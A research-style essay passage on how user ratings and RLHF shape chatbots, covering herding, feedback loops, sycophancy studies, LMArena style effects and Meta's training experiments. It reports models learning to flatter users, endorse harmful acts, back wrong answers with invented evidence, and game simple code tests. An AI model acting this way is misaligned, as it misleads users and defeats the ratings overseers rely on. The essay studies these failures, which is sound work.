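This is closer to p than A is, so the average drifts back towards the truth for any h below 1. To see how fast, let D be the surplus of positive ratings over the number that true approval would produce. The surplus per rating is D/n, and a new rater adds h times that on average, so D grows by a factor of (1 + h/n). Over many ratings D grows roughly as n^h, and the error in the average, D/n, shrinks roughly as n^(h−1). Kiss and Vető (2021) analyse this process, which mathematicians call the elephant random walk, in *Moments of the superdiffusive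 elephant random walk with general step distribution*. Their equations give

expected error ≈ error of the first rating × n^(h−1) / Γ(1 + h)

where Γ is the gamma function, a standard function that is close to 1 here. Take h = 0.8, true approval of 50% and a first rating that happens to be positive. The first error is 50 points, 1,000^(−0.2) is 0.25 and Γ(1.8) is 0.93. After 1,000 ratings the expected error is still about 13 points, so expected approval is about 63%.

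| Chance of copying (h) | Expected approval after 10 ratings | After 100 | After 1,000 | Independent ratings that would be as reliable as 1,000 of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 51% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 61% | 52% | 50% | about 420 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 56% | 52% | about 130 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 71% | 63% | about 9 |

The last column uses Kiss and Vető's formula for the spread of the total, without fixing the first rating. At h = 0.8, chance agreement among the first few raters influences later ratings so strongly that 1,000 ratings provide only about as much information as nine independent ones.

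An h of 0.8 is probably pessimistic when people can easily see all the options. In van de Rijt's experiment, about half of the first 100 participants chose the worse item, compared with 37% of those who saw no counts. Over those 100 choices, the displayed share for the worse item fell from 93% to roughly 75%. An h of about 0.3 fits these figures. The model is crude, though, because it treats false praise and false criticism alike and leaves out ranking.

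Van de Rijt accepts that herding can exaggerate a lead without reversing it. That would be a minor problem for someone choosing a song, but a larger one in training, where the size of the difference between two rewards determines how much the chatbot changes.

### Where herding could enter chatbot ratings

An ordinary thumbs button doesn't show users how anyone else rated the answer, so the herding in these experiments can't occur. Earlier ratings could still influence later ones in a few other ways, but the evidence for those is much weaker.

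The experiments apply most directly to public votes, such as those in a gallery of shared answers or a directory of custom chatbots. A directory sorted by popularity would resemble the version of van de Rijt's experiment in which false leads sometimes lasted, because a chatbot that few people see has little chance to gain votes. Leaderboards also show how people have voted overall, but this can only influence voters who know which model wrote which answer.

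A model's reputation could therefore influence ratings when its name is shown. The direct tests here used AI judges and had mixed results. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), labels changed the verdicts sharply, with Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rising from 11% to 51%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared eight AI judges' rankings of answers to 200 medical questions with and without the models' names. Showing the names made the judges slightly less likely to favour their own answers, but the change was statistically clear for only one judge. Neither result is a good guide to how people react to a model's name.

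For people, there is better evidence that reputation affects which chatbot they use. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude, even when they were paid for accurate answers. About 71% of participants went back to a model they had preferred before. So a model's reputation can change who rates it, whether or not it changes how any one person rates.

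Shared screenshots might influence ratings, though this is conjecture. If a screenshot of a ridiculous answer spreads widely, people may try the same question ready to press thumbs-down. Their ratings would be correlated even though none of them had seen a tally or deliberately coordinated.

### Loops between a chatbot and its users' tastes

A chatbot can also influence the people who rate it. Someone who reads its answers every day may come to expect their length, tone or opinions, and then rate similar answers higher. The company would see approval rise and conclude that the chatbot had improved, even though part of the rise came from the change in users' expectations.

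In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a mathematical model of a similar loop, in which a chatbot and its users learn their beliefs from each other. The chatbot treats users' opinions as new evidence, even though they partly repeat what it told them earlier, and users make the same mistake with the chatbot's opinions. Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the chatbot's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is 1 or less, everyone's belief converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, the repeated evidence outweighs the new evidence and the group becomes confident of something false. With 100 users, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows, so a large user base doesn't guarantee this outcome.

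Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat by measuring the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a new version of GPT. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. They call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain what caused the downturns. They measured what users wrote about, not how users rated answers, so the idea that chatbots change their users' tastes is still mostly conjecture.

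There is firmer evidence for the other half of the loop, in which users' feedback changes the model. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of initially identical models on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican. The two models gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model family. In every run, the average difference was in the expected political direction. However, the researchers deliberately chose an extreme split, and the evidence for the full loop, in which the models' differences attract even more different audiences, comes only from a simulation.

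### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to hide the tally of earlier ratings until a person has rated. This has no downside for private chats, but in a public gallery visitors lose a useful guide to what is worth reading. Van de Rijt suggests that later participants in the music experiments found better songs partly by following the counts.

Hiding earlier ratings does little if the page still sorts by them. Epstein and colleagues cite a study in which an item's position had twice the effect of social influence. Random order removes the advantage of a high position, but Glenski and Weninger, describing earlier work by Lerman and Hogg, note that it can show people a lot of uninteresting content and so reduce engagement. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) finds that sorting by quality leaves outcomes only slightly unpredictable,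 even when people can see how popular each item is. To sort this way, however, a company needs a measure of quality that earlier herding hasn't distorted. It could show items in random order to a small share of visitors and learn only from their ratings, but it would then have fewer ratings to learn from.

Delaying the display of the tally is a compromise. In the copying model with h = 0.8, hiding the tally for the first 50 ratings makes 1,000 ratings worth about 70 independent ones instead of 9. Most of that value comes from the 50 blind ratings, so a company could train on those alone and show the tally afterwards for readers' benefit. However, many items will never reach the threshold. Most comments in Glenski and Weninger's Reddit sample received no votes.

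To keep reputation from influencing ratings, a company can show users two answers without naming the models and ask which is better. Users then have to read twice as much, and a distinctive style may still reveal which model wrote an answer. The method also works poorly in a company's ordinary product, where users know whose chatbot they are using, although the company can still hide which answer came from a new version.

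None of these measures stops the feedback loop once the chatbot has changed what its users like. Pooling feedback from different audiences can at least keep models from diverging. When Törnberg and colleagues replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population, the share of questions on which two small models disagreed fell from 31.9% to 3.8%, with one run per condition. Rival companies would have to share their ratings to do the same. A company alone could reweight its users' ratings to reflect the wider population, but it would need to know their politics, which many users would rather not disclose.

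## Why users rate agreeable answers above better ones

Even if a company corrects for who rates and hides earlier votes, its users may sincerely prefer the worse answer. This preference has at least four causes: people enjoy agreement, they often can't check what they read, they usually rate an answer before finding out how the advice worked, and they respond to its style as well as its content. Fixing one cause can leave the others in place.

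### Pleasure in being agreed with

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models' replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice with human replies, mostly popular Reddit comments. An AI judge recorded whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. In an example published by Stanford (2026), a user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model answered that the pretence seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

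The main result, that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, refers to a gap in percentage points (the article gives both 48 and 49). People endorsed 39% of the actions, while the models endorsed about 87% on average, more than twice the human rate. Each model endorsed between 77% and 94%. If the 49% were a relative increase, the models' average would be only 58%.

These rates exclude the roughly 70% of replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. Across all replies, models explicitly endorsed the action about 25% of the time and people about 12%. Models still endorsed it about twice as often as people, but the gap in percentage points is much smaller.

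Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases, which is weaker evidence of flattery because random answers would score 50%. In a third test, the models endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the tests ran between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

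Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how sycophantic replies affect readers. In two, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether it was said to come from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply, in points on roughly seven-point scales.

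| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
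| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, willingness to make amends fell by about 10% and intention to return rose by about 13%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones.

The imagined conflicts are better evidence of a gap between popularity and quality than the live chat, because they had an independent verdict on who was wrong. For the live chat, the researchers sought out ambiguous conflicts but told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some participants may have been right to prefer the chatbot that approved. None of the experiments had a neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

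The participants didn't seem to recognise flattery. In the preprint, 7% of those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot spontaneously called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% who said this about the disapproving one. A company therefore can't rely on users to give flattering answers lower ratings.

People can also prefer sycophantic AI after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another AI to say it had given the most useful advice.

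Making a model more agreeable may improve its ratings only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of several versions of GPT-5.4-mini that had been given different instructions. On a five-point scale, the version told to put accuracy first scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. But two versions told to be more agreeable scored no higher than the ordinary model, which was already quite agreeable. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small gains.

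In separate tests, Naveed and Fain had a simulated user repeatedly push for wrong answers. The accuracy-first version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 60% and the most sycophantic one with 9%. A company relying only on satisfaction surveys couldn't have distinguished the last two. But the people in the study rated policy discussions rather than these factual answers, and the instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree.

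### How much of the preference reaches the training data

Researchers suspected early on that human ratings teach chatbots to flatter. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and models trained to predict their choices sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher too.

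That work did not establish how often agreement was the right response. Agreeing is right, for example, when a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader on three large sets of human choices to separate such cases from those where the user was wrong. They measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

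| Source of the choices | All claims | Correct factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Annotators from five countries, recruited to study diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest overall, and some of it is justified. But the Chatbot Arena voters are the most like users of a live product, because they judge answers to their own questions. Their preference for agreement was strongest when the user's moral claim was invalid, and it rose from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. However, the two answers on that site usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won for other reasons.

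Training can turn even this modest preference into a large change in behaviour, because a weak KL penalty magnifies small differences in reward. In the Chatbot Arena data, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, with the rest tied. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a score advantage of log(28.4/19.8), or about 0.36. If a reward model learned that advantage, the ideal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would multiply the relative probability of the more agreeable answer by e^(0.36/0.1), or about 37. This is only a rough guide, since a real reward model wouldn't isolate agreement from other qualities so cleanly.

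### When users can't check the answer

A user who doesn't want flattery may still reward a wrong answer because it looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human preferences makes this worse. They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They then gave people the passage and three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

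Training raised the share of answers people approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 47% to 70%. The model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments.

Wen and colleagues found a similar result in programming. They had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded a model for passing the two easiest ones. The share of its programs that people approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, again with little gain in correctness. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 points, even though they had ten minutes and could run the code. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors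 that people look for.

Both models had only about 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model would get more of these answers right. But users also ask stronger models harder questions, and many will spend less than three minutes checking the answer.

Replacing users with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a model compare the answers in which they had planted errors with corrected versions. The model preferred the corrected version 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, but only 72% of the time when it needed a hint. An AI judge is therefore less reliable on errors it can't find by itself.

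### Length, formatting and warmth

Users can upvote an answer for its style even when it neither agrees with them nor deceives them. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange wrote longer but worse answers.

Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, has produced the best-known evidence. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, and the operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. In August 2024 they introduced "style control", which adds a term for presentation:

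P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γd)

Here d measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ how strongly voters reward length. The formula has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. It can separate the effect of length from a model's general quality because the same model writes the longer answer in some contests and the shorter one in others. If γd is 0.25, the longer of two equally good answers wins about 56% of the time.

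Length mattered far more than the other features. With the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The operators warned that the estimates aren't necessarily causal. Some answers are longer because they contain more useful material, so the correction may discount some quality along with the padding.

In April 2025, Meta announced that an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model had come second on LMArena. This version wrote long, enthusiastic answers with plenty of emojis. The different version that Meta had released to the public later came 32nd. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and said Meta should have made clear that it had customised that version to appeal to human voters. Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants. The two versions may have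 differed in more than style, so style may not explain the whole drop in rank.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes would gradually remove that error, but they wouldn't remove an advantage in style. By choosing the highest-scoring variant, a developer can therefore select for voters' tastes without training on any votes or anyone casting fake ones.

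LMArena disputed several of the paper's figures. It also argued that letting one developer test more models isn't unfair to the others, and that testing before release helps developers find the version people like best. That is a reasonable defence of the site as a measure of popularity, but it doesn't show that the most popular version gives the best answers.

When Cheng and colleagues rewrote replies to sound like a close friend, the warmer wording had no clear overall effect on how highly people rated them. It also made no clear difference to how far sycophantic replies changed people's views of the conflict. Making a chatbot sound less friendly is therefore unlikely to prevent undeserved approval.

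### What changes when users rate later

Someone shopping for a television that can show 8K video may be pleased when a chatbot recommends one, then angry when it arrives without 8K. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on this kind of purchase. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, and the customer had to ask about them before buying one or none.

A rating given at the end of a chat depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), a second model simulates the purchase and shows whether the product meets the customer's requirement. The evaluator rates the chat only after seeing this result. Since the result doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, a false promise no longer earns a better rating.

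Liang and colleagues used a language model as the evaluator during training. They then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. The benefit to the customer was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

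| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | Average benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although the first chatbot's customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about advice in general, because the hidden information was one simple fact that the experimenters already knew. An online shop could use its product database to simulate how a purchase would turn out, but no similar database exists for a quarrel between friends.

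Real delayed ratings don't need a simulator, but they take more work than changing when a pop-up appears. The company has to store the conversation in a form it can link to the user, and wait before it can train. Fewer people will answer, and those who received the worst advice may have left. Good advice can also turn out badly by chance, which adds noise. Users never discover some mistakes. In the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer wrongly talked out of a good purchase wouldn't have known to complain.

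These drawbacks matter less for comparing two chatbots than for training one. Given how widely the hindsight ratings varied, about 25 ratings per chatbot would normally be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 2.65 and 3.71, while detecting a difference of a tenth of a point would take about 2,800. A company could therefore send a delayed question to a small random sample of users and use their answers to check whether a version that wins on immediate ratings is also rated higher in hindsight.

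Waiting to collect ratings does less to correct for users' enjoyment of being agreed with. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded not to apologise may be just as satisfied two weeks later, because much of the harm falls on the friend who never got the apology. Liang and colleagues' results on a general test of sycophancy are consistent with this. The original model was sycophantic in 68.5% of cases, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings. That improvement is small compared with the one in shopping. Waiting also may not help with errors that users still can't see, or with their preference for long answers.

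### When users have good reason to prefer the agreeable answer

A critic of user ratings has to say what a better answer would have been, and that is sometimes unclear. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science*, quoted in Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), that popular online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other. Cheng and colleagues answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that no single human baseline fits, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, among other roles. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often expect a neutral opinion from AI. That reason is sound, but a user who wanted the comfort a friend would give could fairly apply a different standard.

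Meng also warned that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy where there is no right answer, supports treating the parts of sycophancy separately. People viewed excited chatbots favourably but not obsequious ones, and some qualities that made a chatbot seem empathetic also made it seem sycophantic. Training against everything on the scale might therefore remove warmth that users have good reason to value.

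Users disagree about sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined discussions about ChatGPT and found serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9% of them, including fears that the chatbot would validate harmful thoughts. Other users valued the validation as emotional support, and some compared it to established psychotherapy methods.

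A more critical chatbot doesn't always produce better results, either. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people drafted emails and revised them with feedback from one of the same four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The accuracy-first version led people to add more words than one of the agreeable versions did, but the finished emails were about equally good with all four. The task may have been too easy to reveal a difference. But if the results are the same, users aren't making a mistake by preferring the more pleasant assistant.

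A thumbs-up reflects both users' knowledge of their own needs, which annotators lack, and the pleasure of feeling understood. The people who chose among three AIs could at least partly separate the two when asked for their reasons, so a company could learn more by asking "Did this solve your problem?" and "Did you feel understood?" separately. Rewording the question won't remove the bias by itself, since Cheng and colleagues asked specifically about quality and participants still rated the sycophantic replies higher.

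## Deciding how much weight user ratings get in training

Users slightly prefer agreeable answers, and training on their ratings can make the chatbot give such answers nearly every time. A developer who trains on ratings therefore has to decide how much weight to give them relative to other rewards, such as annotators' scores for helpfulness, and how strongly to optimize the chatbot for the combined reward.

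### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(reward/β) and divides by a number, Z, that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B)/β)

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a prompt with two possible answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained chatbot would always give the first answer, because its reward is slightly higher. A penalty lets the chatbot sometimes give the second answer, but only a large one preserves the split. The Bradley-Terry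 score gap for 51 to 49 is log(51/49), or about 0.04. If both answers start equally likely, the chatbot gives the majority's choice 51% of the time with a penalty weight (β) of 1, 69% with β = 0.05 and 98% with β = 0.01.

Now suppose the developer adds two rewards: helpfulness with a weight of 0.7, and liking, which is the predicted user rating, with a weight of w. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer explains the flaw and scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for liking. An agreeable answer praises the plan, mentions the flaw in passing, and scores 0.7 and 1.0. Their total rewards are

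- candid: 0.7 × 1.0 + w × 0 = 0.70
- agreeable: 0.7 × 0.7 + w × 1.0 = 0.49 + w

The totals are equal when w is 0.21. With β = 0.05 and both answers equally likely at the start, training leads to these results:

| Weight on liking | Candid answer's lead in reward | Odds after training | Share of agreeable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 67 to 1 for candid | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 9 to 1 for candid | 10% |
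| 0.2 | 0.01 | 1.2 to 1 for candid | 45% |
| 0.3 | −0.09 | 6 to 1 for agreeable | 86% |

A larger β makes the change more gradual without moving the tipping point. With β = 0.2, raising the weight on liking from 0.1 to 0.3 would increase the share of agreeable answers from 37% to 61%. The tipping point does depend on the starting model. If that model gave the candid answer four times as often as the agreeable one, the weight on liking would have to be about 0.28 at β = 0.05 for the two answers to become equally common.

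The tipping point equals the weight on helpfulness times the difference in helpfulness, divided by the difference in liking (0.7 × 0.3 / 1.0). The influence of liking therefore depends on the spread of the scores as well as the weight, so a weight of 0.1 doesn't mean that liking has a tenth of the influence. If typical answers vary widely in liking but little in helpfulness, a small weight on liking can decide most comparisons between them. Rescaling the liking score also changes its influence, even if the weight stays the same.

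These formulas describe training that has run until it can improve no further. Real training only approximates this, but *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) shows how close it can come. The researchers trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one of which reasoned before answering. They added a small bonus, half a standard deviation of the reward, to any answer containing the word "absolutely". At the start, 3% of the ordinary model's answers and 1% of the reasoning model's contained the word. After 100 training steps, the figures were 95% and 96%. This was easy to learn because the KL penalty was very weak and "absolutely" can be added to almost any answer.

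Planning to watch for trouble and stop training when it appears is risky, because early checks can miss it. The ordinary model still used the word in only 3% of answers at step 40 and 19% at step 70, so a check at step 40 would have missed the problem.

### When training increases flattery and when it reduces it

The most complete formal account comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider prompts in which the user has expressed a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that don't. Let p be the share of agreeing answers from the starting model. Let M₁ be the average of e^(reward/β) over its agreeing answers, and M₀ the average over the rest. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

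p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

So flattery grows if M₁ is greater than M₀ and shrinks if it is smaller. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always corrects the user or nearly always agrees, so training changes such a model little, whatever the reward. The largest changes come when the starting model does each about half the time.

When the KL penalty is heavy, training shifts the model toward whichever group of answers has the higher average reward. When the penalty is light, a few exceptionally high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the user and the rest correct the user. Every correction has a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0.4, and the tenth gets 1.0 because it is especially charming. Agreeing answers therefore average 0.46, less than corrections, and training with a penalty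 weight of β = 1 reduces their share slightly, to 19.7%. With β = 0.1, their share rises to 79%. A developer could test a reward with a heavy penalty and see the share of agreeing answers fall, then lighten the penalty and see it rise.

Shapira and colleagues also work out which bias in people's choices produces such a reward. They take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, find the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one, and average them. If people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. If the choices fit badly, the bias has to be large enough to exceed the error. The overall win rate therefore doesn't determine whether training will favor agreement. For example, people might choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth,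 where it is outrageous. The agreeing answer then wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are slightly negative.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken belief or had the user challenge the first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

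They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased flattery on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. So the same optimisation makes a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions but more truthful on a larger number of others. A heavier KL penalty everywhere would limit the added sycophancy but give up the added truthfulness. The 30–40% figure isn't an estimate for a live product, because the researchers told the model which answers to endorse or correct and used general-purpose reward models, not user-signal models.

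User ratings could well encourage more flattery than ratings from independent annotators. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery increases when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to choose the answer that shares it, while an independent annotator may recognize the mistake. Users always judge answers to their own prompts, so if the conjecture is right, it applies to all user ratings. Nobody has yet tested it directly.

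Training can magnify biases other than flattery in this way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to changes in the rater's state, which can affect choices whether or not an answer agrees with anyone.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues have published the clearest test of different weights on real users. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Only the weight on predicted hearts differed, at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At each step the chatbot wrote four candidate answers, and training moved it towards the best-scoring one, while a KL penalty limited the drift. Meta then randomly assigned users of its assistant to the three versions and recorded reactions to at least a million prompts for each.

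| Outcome | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Replies ending with a follow-up question | baseline | about half as many | about half as many |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts. Hearts remained rare in all three versions, at about 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 per 1,000 messages. Han and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals are equivalent to gains of 0.7–19% for the lower weight and 19–37% for the higher one. They treat every prompt as independent, although one enthusiastic user may send dozens, so the true ranges are probably wider. The larger gain is still convincing, but the smaller one could be mostly chance.

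The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight also developed an obvious fault. It said goodbye when users typed gibberish, and said goodbye again when they typed more.

The goodbyes were a conspicuous bad habit, but they probably accounted for few of the extra hearts. If a goodbye was twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, as in the training data, the additional goodbyes would have raised the rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must then have come from something else, most likely the warmer tone.

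Han and colleagues concluded that the version with a weight of 0.1 was a healthy balance. It had about a third of the gain in hearts and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness, and they saw no repetitive goodbyes. But it also had about 60% of the increase in "bye" and asked only half as many follow-up questions. Some side effects were therefore almost fully present at the lowest weight tested, and a developer who looked only at the helpfulness score would have missed them.

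This may be partly because Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts. In the business-plan example, each answer is scored for both helpfulness and liking, so a loss on one can offset a gain on the other. In Han and colleagues' training, the helpfulness reward applied mainly to instructions and reasoning problems, and the safety reward to attempts to provoke harmful answers. On the prompts used for hearts, only the KL penalty discouraged unnecessary goodbyes.

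Williams and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem with simulated users. They mixed standard safety data into each round of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the chatbot still learned most of the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. The chatbot also did better on safety tests, which made the problem harder to detect. The safety data probably had little effect because it came from other conversations and didn't contradict the ratings that rewarded harmful behaviour.

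### Version 12 of Meta's AI characters

Nie and colleagues learned about over-optimisation from a disappointing release of Meta's AI characters. They compared each new version with an earlier one in a week-long A/B test, which randomly gave each user one of the two versions. *Breadth* measured how regularly people used the characters during the week, and *depth* measured how much they used them if they used them at all. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, but version 12 raised breadth by just 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%.

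The reward model scores had shown signs of a problem before the test. Meta had two sets of prompts, one from real users and one from staff and contractors, and on each it measured how often a reward model scored the new version's answer above the old version's. Successful releases usually won 50–65% of these comparisons on user prompts. Version 12 won 70.7% on user prompts but only 43.7% on those from staff and contractors. It had apparently learned to score well on one reward model in ways that didn't raise its score on a second one, trained on different data. Its answers also contained far more emojis.

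According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, but people's actual satisfaction improves only for a while and then often declines. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that the decline may start before the score stops rising, so it isn't safe to keep training until the score levels off. Because the score alone can't show when satisfaction starts to fall, the developer needs a second measure of quality that isn't used in training.

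After version 12, Nie and colleagues decided that a new version should win less than 65% of comparisons according to the reward model, and ideally about 60%. They also began treating a large difference between the two sets of prompts as a sign of overfitting. The next three versions stayed under the 65% limit, and engagement rose again.

The limit is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for the exact number is thin. It comes from a single failure among eight public releases, and Meta also changed the annotators' guidelines and the training data after version 12 to reduce emojis. Version 12 also had to beat an unusually strong predecessor. The main reward came from annotators, so the episode is better evidence about pushing too hard on any learned reward than about thumbs-ups in particular. User signals are noisier, so the safe limit for them may well be lower.

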